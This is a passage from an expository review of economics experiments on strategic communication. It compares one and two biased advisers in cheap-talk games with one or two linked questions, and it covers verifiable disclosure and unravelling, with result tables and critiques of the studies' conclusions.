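In both Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium and Krishna and Morgan's, a receiver does better with two opposed advisers than with one. Battaglini and colleagues tested this with 320 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the two-adviser sessions, one adviser wanted a decision 10 or 20 points higher than the receiver's best, and the other wanted one lower by the same amount. The computer drew a state between 0 and 100 and showed it to both advisers as a ball on a line. A second ball showed each adviser their own preferred decision. Both advisers clicked on the line to report the state, and the receiver saw the two reports together and clicked on a decision. In the control sessions, the receiver heard from one adviser.

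Each student took part in one treatment and kept the same role for 30 rounds, while the computer formed new groups every round. After each round, the group saw the true state, the reports and the decision. The table compares the average losses with the equilibrium predictions. Where it gives two predictions, the first is Gilligan and Krehbiel's and the second is Krishna and Morgan's.

| Advice | Receiver's choice | Bias 10: predicted | Bias 10: observed | Bias 20: predicted | Bias 20: observed |
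|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | Free | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two opposed advisers | Free | 53 or 0 | 94 | 427 or 0 | 307 |
| Two opposed advisers | Proposal or fallback | 73 or 13 | 131 | 187 or 107 | 368 |

These losses are squared errors, so a loss of 94 means a typical miss of about 10 points, and a loss of 383 means one of about 20.

When the receiver had two advisers and a free choice, doubling the bias more than tripled the loss. This counts against Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, and Battaglini and colleagues conclude that their data favour Gilligan and Krehbiel's. The results move in the direction Gilligan and Krehbiel predict but fit their theory only loosely. In the theory, the receiver should choose 50 throughout a middle band that covers 40 percent of states at a bias of 10 and 80 percent at a bias of 20. Receivers chose a number within half a point of 50 in only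 4 percent and 11 percent of rounds, respectively. The theory also predicts that decisions don't rise with the state inside the band, but at the higher bias they rose by about 0.56 points for each point of the state inside it, compared with 0.66 outside. At the lower bias, there was no detectable difference between the rise inside the band and the rise outside it.

The advisers exaggerated heavily. In more than 95 percent of rounds, the state lay between the two reports. The average gap between reports was 48 points at the lower bias and 75 at the higher. If both advisers had reported their favourite decisions, the gaps would have been at most 20 and 40.

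### How much the null result can bear

Adding a second adviser reduced the average loss by about 30 percent at the lower bias and 20 percent at the higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit because each treatment had only four independent observations. The computer kept regrouping students within the same pool, so their choices influenced one another and each pool counts as one observation. Battaglini and colleagues nevertheless treat the lack of a significant difference as a surprising failure of the theory.

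At a bias of 10, the four pools with two advisers had average losses of 71, 83, 101 and 122, and the four with one adviser had average losses of 88, 93, 149 and 207. When each two-adviser pool is compared with each one-adviser pool, the two-adviser pool has the lower loss in 12 of the 16 pairings. At a bias of 20, the losses were 252, 286, 294 and 398 with two advisers and 326, 335, 345 and 526 with one, and the two-adviser pool has the lower loss in 13 of the 16 pairings. With so few pools, even a one-sided rank test, which tests only for a benefit, reaches the usual 5 percent level only if at least 15 of the 16 pairings favour two advisers. If the second adviser made no difference, results at least this favourable would occur by chance 17 percent of the time at a bias of 10 and 10 percent of the time at a bias of 20.

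Combining the two bias levels in one test lowers that probability to about 4 percent, or 8 percent if the test also allows for harm. Battaglini and colleagues did not run this combined test, and it is weak evidence of a benefit because a favorable test is easy to find once the results are known.

At the lower bias, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the second adviser's effect runs from 45 points of extra loss to 125 points saved. At the higher bias, it runs from 70 points of extra loss to 220 points saved. The data are therefore compatible with anything from slight harm to the removal of more than half of the loss. They do rule out the saving of 255 points that Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium implies at a bias of 10, but only because receivers with a single adviser lost less than that, 134 points.

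Battaglini and colleagues also ran sessions that kept the same people together throughout. In these sessions, the statistical significance of some comparisons between one adviser and two changed, though none showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The null result is therefore not very stable, and it does not show that second advisers are useless.

### Confusion, or a good first adviser

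Battaglini and colleagues attribute the small gain to what they call the confusion effect. A receiver with one adviser tends to follow the report, which usually contains some information about the truth. But a receiver who hears two conflicting reports may ignore both and choose 50, as Gilligan and Krehbiel assume.

Receivers chose 50 more often with two advisers than with one, and the difference was statistically significant at the higher bias. But almost every pair of reports conflicted, and receivers chose something other than 50 at least 89 percent of the time, so they froze only occasionally when advisers disagreed.

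The choices of 50 clustered at middle states, where the error is smaller than at the ends of the scale, and this limits how many points the confusion effect could account for. If those states were evenly distributed over Gilligan and Krehbiel's middle band, choices of 50 would account for about 5 of the 94 points lost at a bias of 10 and 57 of the 307 lost at a bias of 20. Even these figures overstate the loss from these choices, because receivers who had used the reports would also have made errors in those rounds. The confusion effect can therefore explain very little of the result at the lower bias, though it may explain part of it at the higher one.

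Some choices of 50 were sensible rather than confused. At a bias of 20, the adviser who wanted lower decisions sometimes reported 0 for states as high as 70, and the other adviser sometimes reported 100 for states just above 20. A receiver who heard 0 and 100 learned little about the state, so 50 was a good choice.

The single adviser's performance seems more important. Advisers in the control sessions overcommunicated, as in the earlier one-adviser experiments. At a bias of 10, their receivers lost less than half as much as they would have in the best equilibrium, so a second adviser had less to add than theory suggests.

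At a bias of 10, decisions made after hearing one adviser were about 3 points too high on average. Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias reduced this lean to about 1 point, a statistically significant change. But the lean accounted for only about 10 of the 134 points lost, and most of the loss came from errors that varied from round to round. At a bias of 20, the second adviser made no clear difference to the lean.

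### Limiting the receiver's choice

Another treatment tested the closed rule. The adviser who wanted higher decisions made the proposal, the other commented, and the fallback was 50. Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory implies that this restriction should help considerably at a bias of 20, but the loss was higher with the restriction (368) than without it (307), although the difference was not statistically significant. At a bias of 10, the loss was also higher with the restriction (131 against 94), and the evidence of harm was somewhat stronger (p = 0.057).

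At the lower bias, most of the harm to receivers came from the proposer's power to set the alternative. If the bias is 10 and the state is 20, the proposer asks for 30, and a receiver who refuses gets 50, which is worse. Proposers asked for almost exactly their favourite decision in 70 percent of rounds at the lower bias and 53 percent at the higher. Receivers ended up with that decision in 61 percent of rounds at the lower bias and 37 percent at the higher, and with their own best decision in only 2 or 3 percent.

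At a bias of 10, a proposal of 60 probably means that the state is 50, so the fallback is better. Receivers rejected more than half of the proposals between 50 and 50 plus twice the bias, and accepted nearly all proposals below 50. This was sensible, but proposers still pulled decisions upward. Across the two levels of bias, that pull added more than 40 points to the average loss, compared with 1 to 7 points when receivers chose freely.

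The commenting adviser became more useful when Battaglini and colleagues let him or her name a range of states instead of a single number. At a bias of 10, the receiver's loss then fell to 75, significantly below the 134 with one adviser and a free choice. At a bias of 20, the loss was 351, not clearly different from the 383 in the same one-adviser condition. The result at a bias of 10 is the best evidence in the study that a second adviser can improve a decision on a single question, but it comes from one of several follow-up treatments and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

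### Advisers who speak in turn

The Hong Kong advisers all reported at the same time. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) had advisers report in turn, and varied the number of advisers, the size of their biases and whether the biases were opposed. Receivers did no better with two opinions than with one, whichever direction the second adviser was biased. This conflicts with Krishna and Morgan's result that two advisers with opposed biases always help when they report in turn. Receivers still extracted more information than theory predicts, and about the same amount in every arrangement.

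According to Minozzi and Woon, advisers used a simple strategy, "naive exaggeration", and receivers recognised it and adjusted. This would make a second adviser redundant. If an adviser reliably adds 20 to the truth, a receiver who hears 70 can work out that the state is 50, and hearing 30 from a second adviser who reliably subtracts 20 leads to the same answer. A second adviser who knows the same fact can help only if the receiver has trouble interpreting the first. These receivers apparently had less trouble than Cai and Wang's. Like the Hong Kong result, though, this is a finding of no difference, so it rules out only benefits large enough for the experiment to detect.

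Bayindir and colleagues (2020), in *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication*, compared different orders of speaking with 92 students at a Turkish university. Two payoff tables, A and B, were equally likely. Both advisers knew which one applied, and each told the receiver "A" or "B". The receiver then chose an action. The right action earned the receiver 9 lira and each adviser 0.50, while the wrong action earned the receiver 1 lira and each adviser 4.50. Both advisers therefore had an interest in misleading the receiver. In equilibrium, each message is true half the time, whatever the order of speaking.

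The students played in 23 fixed groups. In 12 rounds the advisers spoke at the same time, in another 12 the second adviser heard the first before speaking, and in another 12 the receiver chose between these two arrangements. The table gives the results for the first two kinds of round.

| | Advisers speak at once | Second adviser hears the first |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were true | 54% | 53% |
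| Rounds in which the messages agreed | 51% | 46% |
| Agreeing messages that were true | 58% | 55% |
| Agreeing messages that the receiver followed | 57% | 60% |

Bayindir and colleagues conclude that the excess honesty of single advisers becomes insignificant once there are two, but their evidence for a change is weak. Advisers still told the truth slightly more than half the time, and the excess narrowly missed significance across all three parts of the experiment (p = 0.057). The experiment also had no one-adviser treatment, so they compare their results with earlier studies that used other participants.

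They also describe receivers as too trusting, which is true only relative to equilibrium, where messages contain no information. If agreeing messages are true 58 percent of the time, a receiver earns the most by following every one of them, so by that standard the students trusted too little.

When the advisers spoke in turn, the first told the truth exactly half the time. The second told the truth 54 percent of the time after a true message and 59 percent of the time after a false one. Second advisers were thus somewhat inclined to contradict a lie, even though it was in their interest to support it. For a receiver who simply combines the two messages, Bayindir and colleagues recommend having the advisers speak at the same time, because agreement is then more common and more reliable. If the advisers speak in turn, the researchers suggest that the receiver ignore the first and follow the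 second.

When advisers spoke in turn, always following the second speaker would have been right in about 57 percent of rounds. When they spoke at once, following them if they agreed and guessing if they didn't would have been right in about 54 percent. These figures slightly favour having advisers speak in turn, but they are a weak basis for choosing an order, because both are close to a coin toss and second speakers were not honest significantly more than half the time. When receivers could choose, they picked each order about equally often, and they tended to stay with simultaneous advice after it had just worked.

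Because these advisers always wanted the same thing, the experiment also leaves open how order affects opposed advisers.

### Biases the receiver cannot see

In the experiments described so far, the receiver knew what each adviser wanted. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two advisers, each with a bias that only he or she knew, reported at the same time on a single number. At first their reports revealed more than theory predicts, but the advisers exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down.

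*Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012), an earlier paper on the same kind of game, describes how this happens. Students at the University of Pittsburgh, 66 of them advisers, played 24 to 32 rounds. The state was a number from −100 to 100. One adviser always wanted a higher decision than the receiver did, and the other wanted a lower one. The computer drew the size of each difference, between 0 and 50, anew each round. Receivers usually chose a decision near the midpoint of the two reports.

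Averaging two advisers' reports gives each adviser a reason to exaggerate by more than their own bias. Suppose an adviser wants a decision 20 above the truth and expects the rival to report 30 below it. To bring the average to 20 above the truth, the adviser has to report 70 above it. In general, an adviser's best report is the truth plus twice their own bias plus the rival's expected exaggeration in the other direction. If the rival has an equal and opposite bias and comes to expect a report 70 above the truth, the rival should report 110 below it. If both keep adjusting, their reports reach the ends of the scale and no longer convey any information. The same incentive may explain why the Hong Kong advisers, whose biases were known, went so far past the decisions they preferred.

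The Pittsburgh advisers moved in this direction but not all the way. Their reports tracked the best replies to what they had seen of their rivals, but were consistently less extreme. Only 10 of the 66 sent their least exaggerated report after their most exaggerated one. By the last round, they were exaggerating more than either their own biases or their rivals' past behaviour could explain. According to the 2016 paper, advisers similarly knew that they had to exaggerate, but they did so in an understated way and adjusted too little to their own bias and to their opponents.

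Receivers did worse as the reports moved apart. Averaging cancels two opposite exaggerations only if they are equal in size, and here the biases usually differed. If the state is 0 and the biases are 45 upward and 5 downward, advisers who add their biases once will report 45 and −5, so the midpoint is 20. If they add their biases twice, the midpoint is 40. The receiver cannot correct for this without knowing which adviser has the larger bias.

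The 2012 experiment was mainly a study of honesty. In some sessions, the instructions called the advisers "lobbyists" and warned that lobbyists may not want to tell the truth. The other sessions used neutral labels. After controlling for what advisers had seen of their rivals, the researchers found that those labelled lobbyists at first let their biases influence their reports more than the other advisers did. By the last round the difference had disappeared, and both groups exaggerated persistently. Minozzi and Woon conclude that competition crowds out an initial reluctance to lie.

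That reading is plausible, but the experiment had no sessions with a single adviser, so it cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of practice. Cai and Wang's single advisers did not become less informative over 31 rounds, which suggests that competition matters, though the receiver in that game knew the adviser's bias. The students may also have been learning how the game worked. Someone who learns that the receiver splits the difference between the two advisers will exaggerate more, whether or not lying ever bothered them.

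Another possible objection is that the numeric format encourages exaggeration, since it is easy to add a few points to a number. Minozzi and Woon (2024) tested this in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, a one-adviser experiment with 74 participants. Some advisers sent a number and others wrote free text. The correlation between the true state and the receiver's decision was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with free text, so free text, if anything, conveyed more information. Advisers gained more from free text than receivers did. The experiment doesn't show whether free text would also slow the escalation between two rival advisers, because it had only one adviser.

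### Average, discount or freeze

Suppose a receiver hears 100 from an adviser who wants higher decisions and 60 from one who wants lower decisions. The receiver can average the reports and choose 80, correct each report for likely exaggeration, or ignore both and choose 50.

When the advisers spoke at the same time, receivers in these experiments often averaged the two reports. Battaglini and colleagues saw this in their own data and note that receivers in the 2016 experiment did the same. Averaging works even if the receiver doesn't know how large the biases are, as long as the two advisers exaggerate by the same amount in opposite directions. But it is inaccurate near the ends of the scale. If the state is 90 and both advisers exaggerate by 30, one reports 60 but the other can report no more than 100, so the midpoint is 80. Decisions in Hong Kong fell short in this way. When the state was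 90, the average decision was about 84 with a bias of 10 and 72 with a bias of 20, according to the fitted lines. Some of that shortfall could come from receivers who froze.

A receiver who knew the advisers' habits could do better by correcting for them. The report of 100 is consistent with any state from 70 upward, so it adds little. Adding the usual 30 to the report of 60 gives 90, the correct answer. The receivers in the 2019 experiment seem to have corrected reports this way, about as well with one adviser as with two. Such corrections work only while exaggeration is predictable. When biases were hidden, exaggeration differed between advisers and grew over time, so a correction that worked early on would have been too small later. In the experiments on two linked questions, Vespa and Wilson found that receivers' rules of thumb varied with the advisers' biases.

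Freezing was the rarest of these responses where researchers could count it. It does the receiver no harm when the reports are 0 and 100, because their midpoint is 50 anyway. After reports of 100 and 60 it is a mistake, because the adviser who wants lower decisions has no reason to say 60 unless the state is at least 60.

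## Experiments with two advisers on two linked questions

When opposed advisers report on a single number, the receiver has to guess how far each has shifted it. With two linked questions, Battaglini's construction removes the need to guess, because the receiver takes from each adviser only the information that adviser has no wish to distort. Vespa and Wilson tested whether people find this solution in an experiment with 249 students at New York University.

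### Two points on two circles

The computer picked a point on each of two circles. Each point could be at any of 360 degrees, so there were 129,600 possible states, all equally likely. Two advisers saw both points, and each recommended a point on each circle. The receiver, who knew both advisers' biases, saw the recommendations and then chose a point on each circle. Players earned $20 if the decision matched their own favourite points exactly. They lost $8 for every 45 degrees of distance from those points, but never earned less than $5.

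Vespa and Wilson used circles to avoid Ambrus and Takahashi's objection that two reports can imply a state outside the possible range. A circle has no ends, so if the reports imply an answer of 370 degrees, the receiver can read it as 10 degrees. Full revelation therefore has a better chance in this design than in many real decisions.

The students first played 15 rounds in changing groups of three, with five rounds in each role. In the last five rounds, everyone was a receiver and responded to recommendations that advisers in other groups had sent earlier. Those advisers earned nothing from the new decisions, so receivers had no reason to be kind or spiteful towards them.

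The three treatments differed only in the direction of the biases. In the unrotated treatment, each adviser was unbiased on one question and wanted a decision 60 degrees higher on the other. For the other two treatments, Vespa and Wilson rotated both biases by the same angle, which kept their size at about 60 degrees but made each adviser biased on both questions. The fully rotated treatment used the biases from the earlier worked example, (−45, 45) and (45, 45), and the partly rotated one used (−30, 50) and (50, 30). Full revelation is an equilibrium in all three treatments, but in the rotated ones the receiver must compare the advisers' reports across questions.

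Vespa and Wilson measured success by the distance between the decision and the state, calculated as the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. A receiver who learns nothing misses by about 138 degrees on average. Efficiency is the share of that distance the receiver eliminates, so babbling scores 0 percent and full revelation 100 percent. A receiver who learned one point exactly and guessed the other would score about 35 percent.

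The table gives the efficiency in the last five rounds and the weight receivers gave to the gap between the advisers' reports on the other question. A weight of −0.50 means that receivers subtracted half of that gap.

| Treatment | Efficiency | Weight on the other question's gap: theory | Observed, question one | Observed, question two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 77% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
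| Partly rotated | 56% | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Fully rotated | 39% | −0.50 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

These efficiencies correspond to average errors of about 32, 61 and 84 degrees. Receivers chose the exact state in 58 of 240 decisions in the unrotated treatment, but in only 1 of 665 in the two rotated treatments combined. Even so, 93 percent of receivers in the partly rotated treatment and 67 percent in the fully rotated one did clearly better than random guessing.

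### Why rotation hurt

The receiver's rule works only if advisers exaggerate in the direction of their own bias. On average, they came close to doing so. In the unrotated treatment, the first adviser added almost nothing on the question where they had no bias and about 48 degrees on the other. Individual messages followed this pattern less closely, especially in the rotated treatments. In the unrotated treatment, 82 percent of messages lay within 10 degrees of the required direction, compared with 59 percent in the partly rotated treatment and 49 percent in the fully rotated one.

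Receivers, however, treated the two questions as separate problems. In the rotated treatments, the weights they gave to reports on the other question were statistically indistinguishable from zero, where theory requires weights near one half. They reasoned quite well within each question. When the advisers' biases were opposed, most receivers averaged the two reports and gave more weight to the less biased adviser. When both advisers wanted a higher decision, most receivers took the lower report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias, though a large minority still averaged the reports.

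In the worked example, the true state was (100, 100) and the two advisers sent the messages (55, 145) and (122.5, 122.5). A receiver who followed the common rules would average the reports on question one and choose 88.75. On question two, the receiver would subtract the bias of 45 from the lower report, 122.5, and choose 77.5. This decision is about 25 degrees from the truth and would earn about $15.50, compared with $20 for the rule that uses both questions. A receiver who averaged on both questions would miss by about 36 degrees.

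Subtracting 45 degrees would have been correct if both advisers had added their full bias. But the second adviser added only half, and the receiver could have detected this from question one, where the reports were 67.5 degrees apart instead of the 90 degrees that full exaggeration by both would have produced. A fixed discount can be right on average, but it stays the same when an adviser exaggerates more or less than usual.

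Vespa and Wilson also calculated how well receivers could have done with the messages they actually got. If receivers had followed the theory's rule, efficiency would have been 81 percent in the partly rotated treatment and 72 percent in the fully rotated one. Advisers' irregular messages therefore account for a little under half of the shortfall from full revelation, and receivers' mistakes for the rest.

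Ignoring the other question accounts for only part of the receivers' share. The best rule that treats the questions separately would have scored 75 percent in the partly rotated treatment and 59 percent in the fully rotated one, so ignoring the connection lowered the score by 6 and 13 points. Receivers scored a further 19 or 20 points below even that simpler rule. Those who followed no clear rule did much worse than the others. In the fully rotated treatment, receivers also chose a point on the wrong side of the circle in 28 percent of cases. Two heavily exaggerated reports can be more than half a circle apart, and the receiver may then look for the state on the shorter arc between them when it lies on the longer one. This mistake would be impossible on a straight line, so people would probably do better than 39 percent with ordinary numbers.

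On the other hand, treating the questions separately may have made the messages worse. As in the experiments on a single question, averaging rewards advisers for exaggerating further. Vespa and Wilson attribute most of the extra irregularity in the fully rotated treatment to this incentive. Advisers in that treatment could have done better by exaggerating more than they did, so accuracy might fall further with experience. The unrotated treatment is more likely to be stable, because most advisers and receivers were already responding to each other as well as they could.

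Two variations tested whether the display or a lack of practice explained the results. In one, students placed a single point on a flat map instead of using two circles. In the other, they played 15 final rounds as receivers instead of five. Vespa and Wilson report no substantial change in either case. Fifteen rounds may still be too few to discover a rule this unfamiliar, and nobody taught it to the students.

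### Two advisers against one

Vespa and Wilson did not include a treatment with one adviser, so their results don't show how much the second one contributed. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) compared one adviser with two in a much simpler game, with 492 students at National Taiwan University. The state was left or right and up or down, with all four combinations equally likely. Advisers recommended one of the four, and the receiver chose one. Students kept the same role for 50 rounds, and the results come from the last 30.

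The table shows the payoffs in one version of the game when the state is left-up.

| Decision | First adviser | Second adviser | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Left-down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Right-up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Right-down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each adviser's favourite decision differs from the receiver's. Suppose the receiver listens to the first adviser only about left or right and to the second only about up or down. If the second adviser truthfully says "up", the first can only choose between left-up, which is worth 20 to them, and right-up, which is worth nothing, so they truthfully say "left". The second adviser has the same reason to be honest if the first is honest.

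Lai and colleagues varied how strong this reason was. In the fully aligned game, each adviser's favourite decision always matched the receiver's on that adviser's own part of the question. If the receiver followed an adviser's report on that part, the adviser therefore did best to be honest about it, whatever the other adviser said. In the partly aligned game, this held in three of the four states. In the fourth, honesty was best only if the adviser was at least 69 percent sure that the other would be honest. A relabelled version of the partly aligned game gave the first adviser a less natural part, which was whether the state belonged to the pair "left-up or right-down" or the pair "right-up or left-down".

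The table shows how often receivers chose their best decision, which they would do 25 percent of the time by guessing. In the last column, each adviser could speak only about his or her own part.

| Game | One adviser | Two advisers, any recommendation | Two advisers, own part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | 45% | 73% | Not run |
| Partly aligned | 39% | 48% | 84% |
| Partly aligned, relabelled | Not run | 46% | 84% |

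In both games, results were better in all four sessions with two advisers than in any of the four sessions with one. This is much clearer evidence than the Hong Kong experiment on a single question provides.

The gain was smaller in the partly aligned game because advisers often lied in the state where their interests conflicted most with the receiver's. When the state was left-down, for example, the first adviser earned 20 from the correct decision and 60 from right-up. First advisers recommended right-up in 47 percent of these cases and the truth in only 26 percent. If receivers had taken only "right" from the first adviser and "down" from the second, they would have chosen right-down, and the first adviser would have earned nothing from the lie. But receivers sometimes chose right-up or the correct decision when the recommendations conflicted, so recommending right-up earned first advisers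 about 21 points on average, the same as telling the truth.

Restricting each adviser to one part removed this uncertainty, because the two messages could no longer contradict each other. Receivers followed the messages at least 91 percent of the time. In the states where lying was most tempting, advisers told the truth about their own part in 79 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 33 to 43 percent when they could recommend anything.

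### Messages that point to an impossible state

Restricting each adviser to one part of the question works less well if the advisers can still contradict each other indirectly. Lai and colleagues tested this by removing the state right-down from the restricted game. If the first adviser then says "right" and the second says "down", their messages together point to an impossible state, as the analysts' reports did in Ambrus and Takahashi's budget example.

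Full revelation is still an equilibrium in this game, but only if the receiver responds to "right" and "down" by choosing left-up at least 80 percent of the time. That response would deter both advisers from lying, but it makes sense only if the receiver thinks both may have misreported. If mistakes are rare, it is far more likely that only one has, in which case the state is right-up or left-down. Theorists therefore call the beliefs that support this equilibrium implausible.

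The equilibrium requires receivers to choose left-up after "right" and "down", but they did so only 21 percent of the time. They chose right-up 43 percent of the time and left-down 34 percent. When asked at the end what state such a pair of messages indicated, none said left-up. Receivers' choices made lying profitable. If the state was right-up, the second adviser earned 20 from the correct decision but, given how receivers responded, could expect about 32 by falsely saying "down" if the first adviser truthfully said "right".

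Many advisers took the opportunity. When the state was left-down, the share of first advisers who truthfully said "left" fell from 89 percent with four states to 40 percent with three. When it was right-up, the share of second advisers who truthfully said "up" fell from 79 to 41 percent, although that change was not statistically significant because one session went the other way. Receivers chose their best decision 84 percent of the time with four states but 67 percent with three, even though guessing is easier with three. On a stricter measure, which also requires both messages to be true, the rate fell from 84 to 50 percent.

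Advisers were honest when there were four states because lying would have cost them money. The labels alone cannot explain their honesty, since both games used the same four words.

### A share of honest advisers

Even with three states, some advisers kept telling the truth when lying paid better. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2011), an earlier working paper, offers an explanation based on a separate run of the three-state game with somewhat different payoffs. It classed 19 of 44 advisers, or 43 percent, as honest because they told the truth more than 70 percent of the time in the state where lying was tempting. Moving that threshold ten percentage points either way changed the count by at most two.

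The paper then assumes that a fixed share of advisers always tell the truth and that the rest say whatever pays best. The profit-seeking advisers are honest when the state is left-up but lie in the one other state where lying pays. A receiver who hears "right" and "down" knows that a profit-seeking adviser has lied, but not which one, so chooses between right-up and left-down at random. This equilibrium doesn't need implausible beliefs, because the receiver now expects to hear "right" and "down" some of the time.

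If half the advisers are honest, receivers always make the right decision when the state is left-up. In each of the other two states, they are right half the time because the adviser tempted to lie is honest, and another quarter of the time because they guess correctly after a lie. Receivers should therefore be right 83 percent of the time on average across the three states, close to the 78 percent observed. On the stricter measure, the model predicts 67 percent, compared with 60 percent observed.

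The match is reasonable but not strong evidence, since Lai and colleagues built the model after seeing the data. The classification also doesn't show why people were honest. Some may have disliked lying, while others may not have noticed that lying would benefit them, which seems to have been common among the single advisers Lafky and co-authors studied. People who were honest only because they missed this might start lying once they understood the game better.

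### Which part to ask each adviser about

One possible reason a second adviser helped more here than on a single question is that each adviser in the Taiwanese games could usually report one part of the answer honestly without losing by it, and the two parts together gave the whole answer. On a single question, the second report was useful mainly for correcting the first.

Receivers with a single adviser also had more room to improve than in Hong Kong, where single advisers overcommunicated. In the best equilibrium of the Taiwanese games with one adviser, the receiver chooses correctly half the time, and the receivers in the experiment did slightly worse. Lai and colleagues suggest that advisers who could be truthful about one part felt less need to be truthful about the other. The Taiwanese games were also much simpler, with four possible states instead of a whole scale, so the experiments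 are only roughly comparable.

As a remedy, Vespa and Wilson propose changing how the issue is divided. Someone who sets the terms of a discussion can often do this, for example by requiring advisers to report particular measures or by telling jurors how to interpret testimony. In the worked example, the receiver could ask the first adviser only for the sum of the two numbers and the second only for the difference, so that neither would have a stake in what he or she reports.

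They did not test this remedy directly, because their treatments changed the advisers' biases and not the questions the receiver asked. The relabelled game of Lai and colleagues comes closer to a test, because the first adviser's part was a combination of the two original questions. When that adviser could report only the combination, the receiver's success rate rose from 46 to 84 percent, the same level as in the game with the more natural division. People could therefore combine information across questions when each message contained only the part worth trusting, but they had much more trouble extracting that part from full recommendations. This game had four states, and it would be useful to repeat the test with Vespa and Wilson's larger set.

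Like Battaglini's construction, the remedy requires that the receiver know the direction of each bias and that the two biases not lie along the same line. The three-state game adds a third condition, that the parts should be able to vary independently. If some pairs of answers are impossible, an adviser may gain by lying to produce one, and the receiver then needs a response that deters the lie and that he or she would be willing to choose.

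## Experiments where advisers can withhold evidence but not forge it

In every experiment described so far, the advisers' messages were cheap talk. Many real advisers hold evidence, such as a laboratory result or a set of accounts, that they can withhold but not fake. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. The receiver can trust the evidence shown but has to work out what the adviser left out.

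### Why silence should give an adviser away

Suppose an adviser sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either show it to the receiver or stay silent. The receiver wants to guess the number, and the adviser wants the guess to be as high as possible. In cheap talk, the receiver would have no reason to believe anything this adviser said. But the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that when the adviser can show evidence, the receiver should learn the number even though the adviser is free to withhold it.

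If every adviser stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3. An adviser with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show it. Once those advisers show their numbers, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, so the best guess after silence falls to 2, and an adviser with a 3 should show it too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an adviser with a 2 should also show it. Only an adviser with a 1 gains nothing by showing it. Economists call this unravelling. In equilibrium the receiver reads silence as a 1, and every adviser with a higher number shows it.

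The argument assumes that showing evidence costs nothing and that the receiver knows both what the adviser wants and that the adviser has the evidence. If advisers have no evidence half the time, for example, they are often silent because they have nothing to show. If those with evidence hide 1s and 2s, the average number when an adviser is silent is about 2.6, so an adviser with a 2 loses nothing by staying silent.

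Receivers must also be suspicious enough of silence. If they keep guessing 3 when an adviser says nothing, advisers who hold a 1 or a 2 profit from hiding it.

### Opposed advisers with the same evidence

In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a second adviser can make this suspicion unnecessary. Suppose the second adviser sees the same number, can also prove it, and wants the guess to be as low as possible. The receiver is naive and guesses 3 whenever neither adviser shows the number. If the number is 2, the second adviser shows it, because that adviser prefers a guess of 2 to a guess of 3. If the number is 4, the first adviser shows it. If it is 3, both may stay silent, and the guess is still right.

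The same reasoning works for any guess the receiver might make after silence. A wrong guess is either too high or too low, so one of the two advisers would rather have the truth known. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition that, for each state, some adviser must want that state to be known. Two advisers who both want high guesses don't meet this condition, because neither would reveal a 2 to a naive receiver.

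The advisers' biases need not be extreme. In the earlier cheap-talk example with opposed biases of 10, one adviser had a reason to provoke a clash when the state was 45. With evidence, the other adviser could prove that the state was 45, so the first adviser would gain nothing from the clash.

However, both advisers must hold the evidence. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study advisers who may each have separate evidence about a yes-or-no question, or none. If disclosure is free, adding a second adviser gives the receiver that adviser's evidence but doesn't change what the first one discloses. Whatever the second shows, the first still wants his or her own message to leave the receiver with the most favourable impression possible.

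When disclosing evidence is costly, adding a second adviser can make the first disclose less. Suppose an adviser wants the receiver to think "yes" is likely, and privately puts its probability at 60 percent. Disclosing its evidence would bring the receiver to 60 percent too, while silence would leave the receiver at 50 percent. If preparing the evidence costs the adviser exactly what those 10 percentage points are worth to it, it is indifferent between the two. If there is a second adviser, the first expects the second's evidence to move the receiver towards 60 percent, say to 54 percent on average, even if the first says nothing. Silence then loses the first adviser only 6 points, which are worth less than the cost of disclosing, so it stays silent.

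This happens whichever way the second adviser is biased. Kartik and colleagues show that the lost disclosure can outweigh the new evidence, leaving the receiver worse off with two opposed advisers than with one. They see this as a reason for caution about adversarial legal procedures, where preparing evidence is expensive. The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs money, as it did for Honda in 2015, when American regulators fined the company $70 million for failing to report deaths and injuries. Under such penalties, a second adviser encourages the first to disclose more, and the receiver gains from both the extra disclosure and the second adviser's evidence.

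### What one adviser hides

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling with a single adviser in a game like the one above. The adviser saw a number and either showed it or stayed silent, and the receiver then guessed the number. Participants played 45 rounds, each with randomly assigned roles and a new anonymous partner, so they could learn how the game looked from both sides.

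Unravelling remained well short of complete throughout the experiment. After silence, most receivers consistently guessed higher than they would in equilibrium, and many guessed far above the average number that advisers were hiding. Advisers generally took advantage of this. After further tests, Jin and colleagues rejected risk aversion, concern for the other player and random error as explanations. They attribute the high guesses to receivers' naivety about what silence implies.

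The experimenters also tried to correct this mistake. Telling receivers the true number after every round worked, but real consumers seldom get such feedback. Telling them the average number that advisers had disclosed made no difference. Telling them what share of advisers had disclosed each number improved their guesses and led advisers to disclose more. Receivers could apparently use information about who stays silent, but didn't work it out for themselves.

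Naive receivers may not fully explain why advisers withhold evidence. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, cite an experiment by Benndorf and co-authors in which the receiver was a computer, which could not be naive. Some people still hid evidence they would have done better to show.

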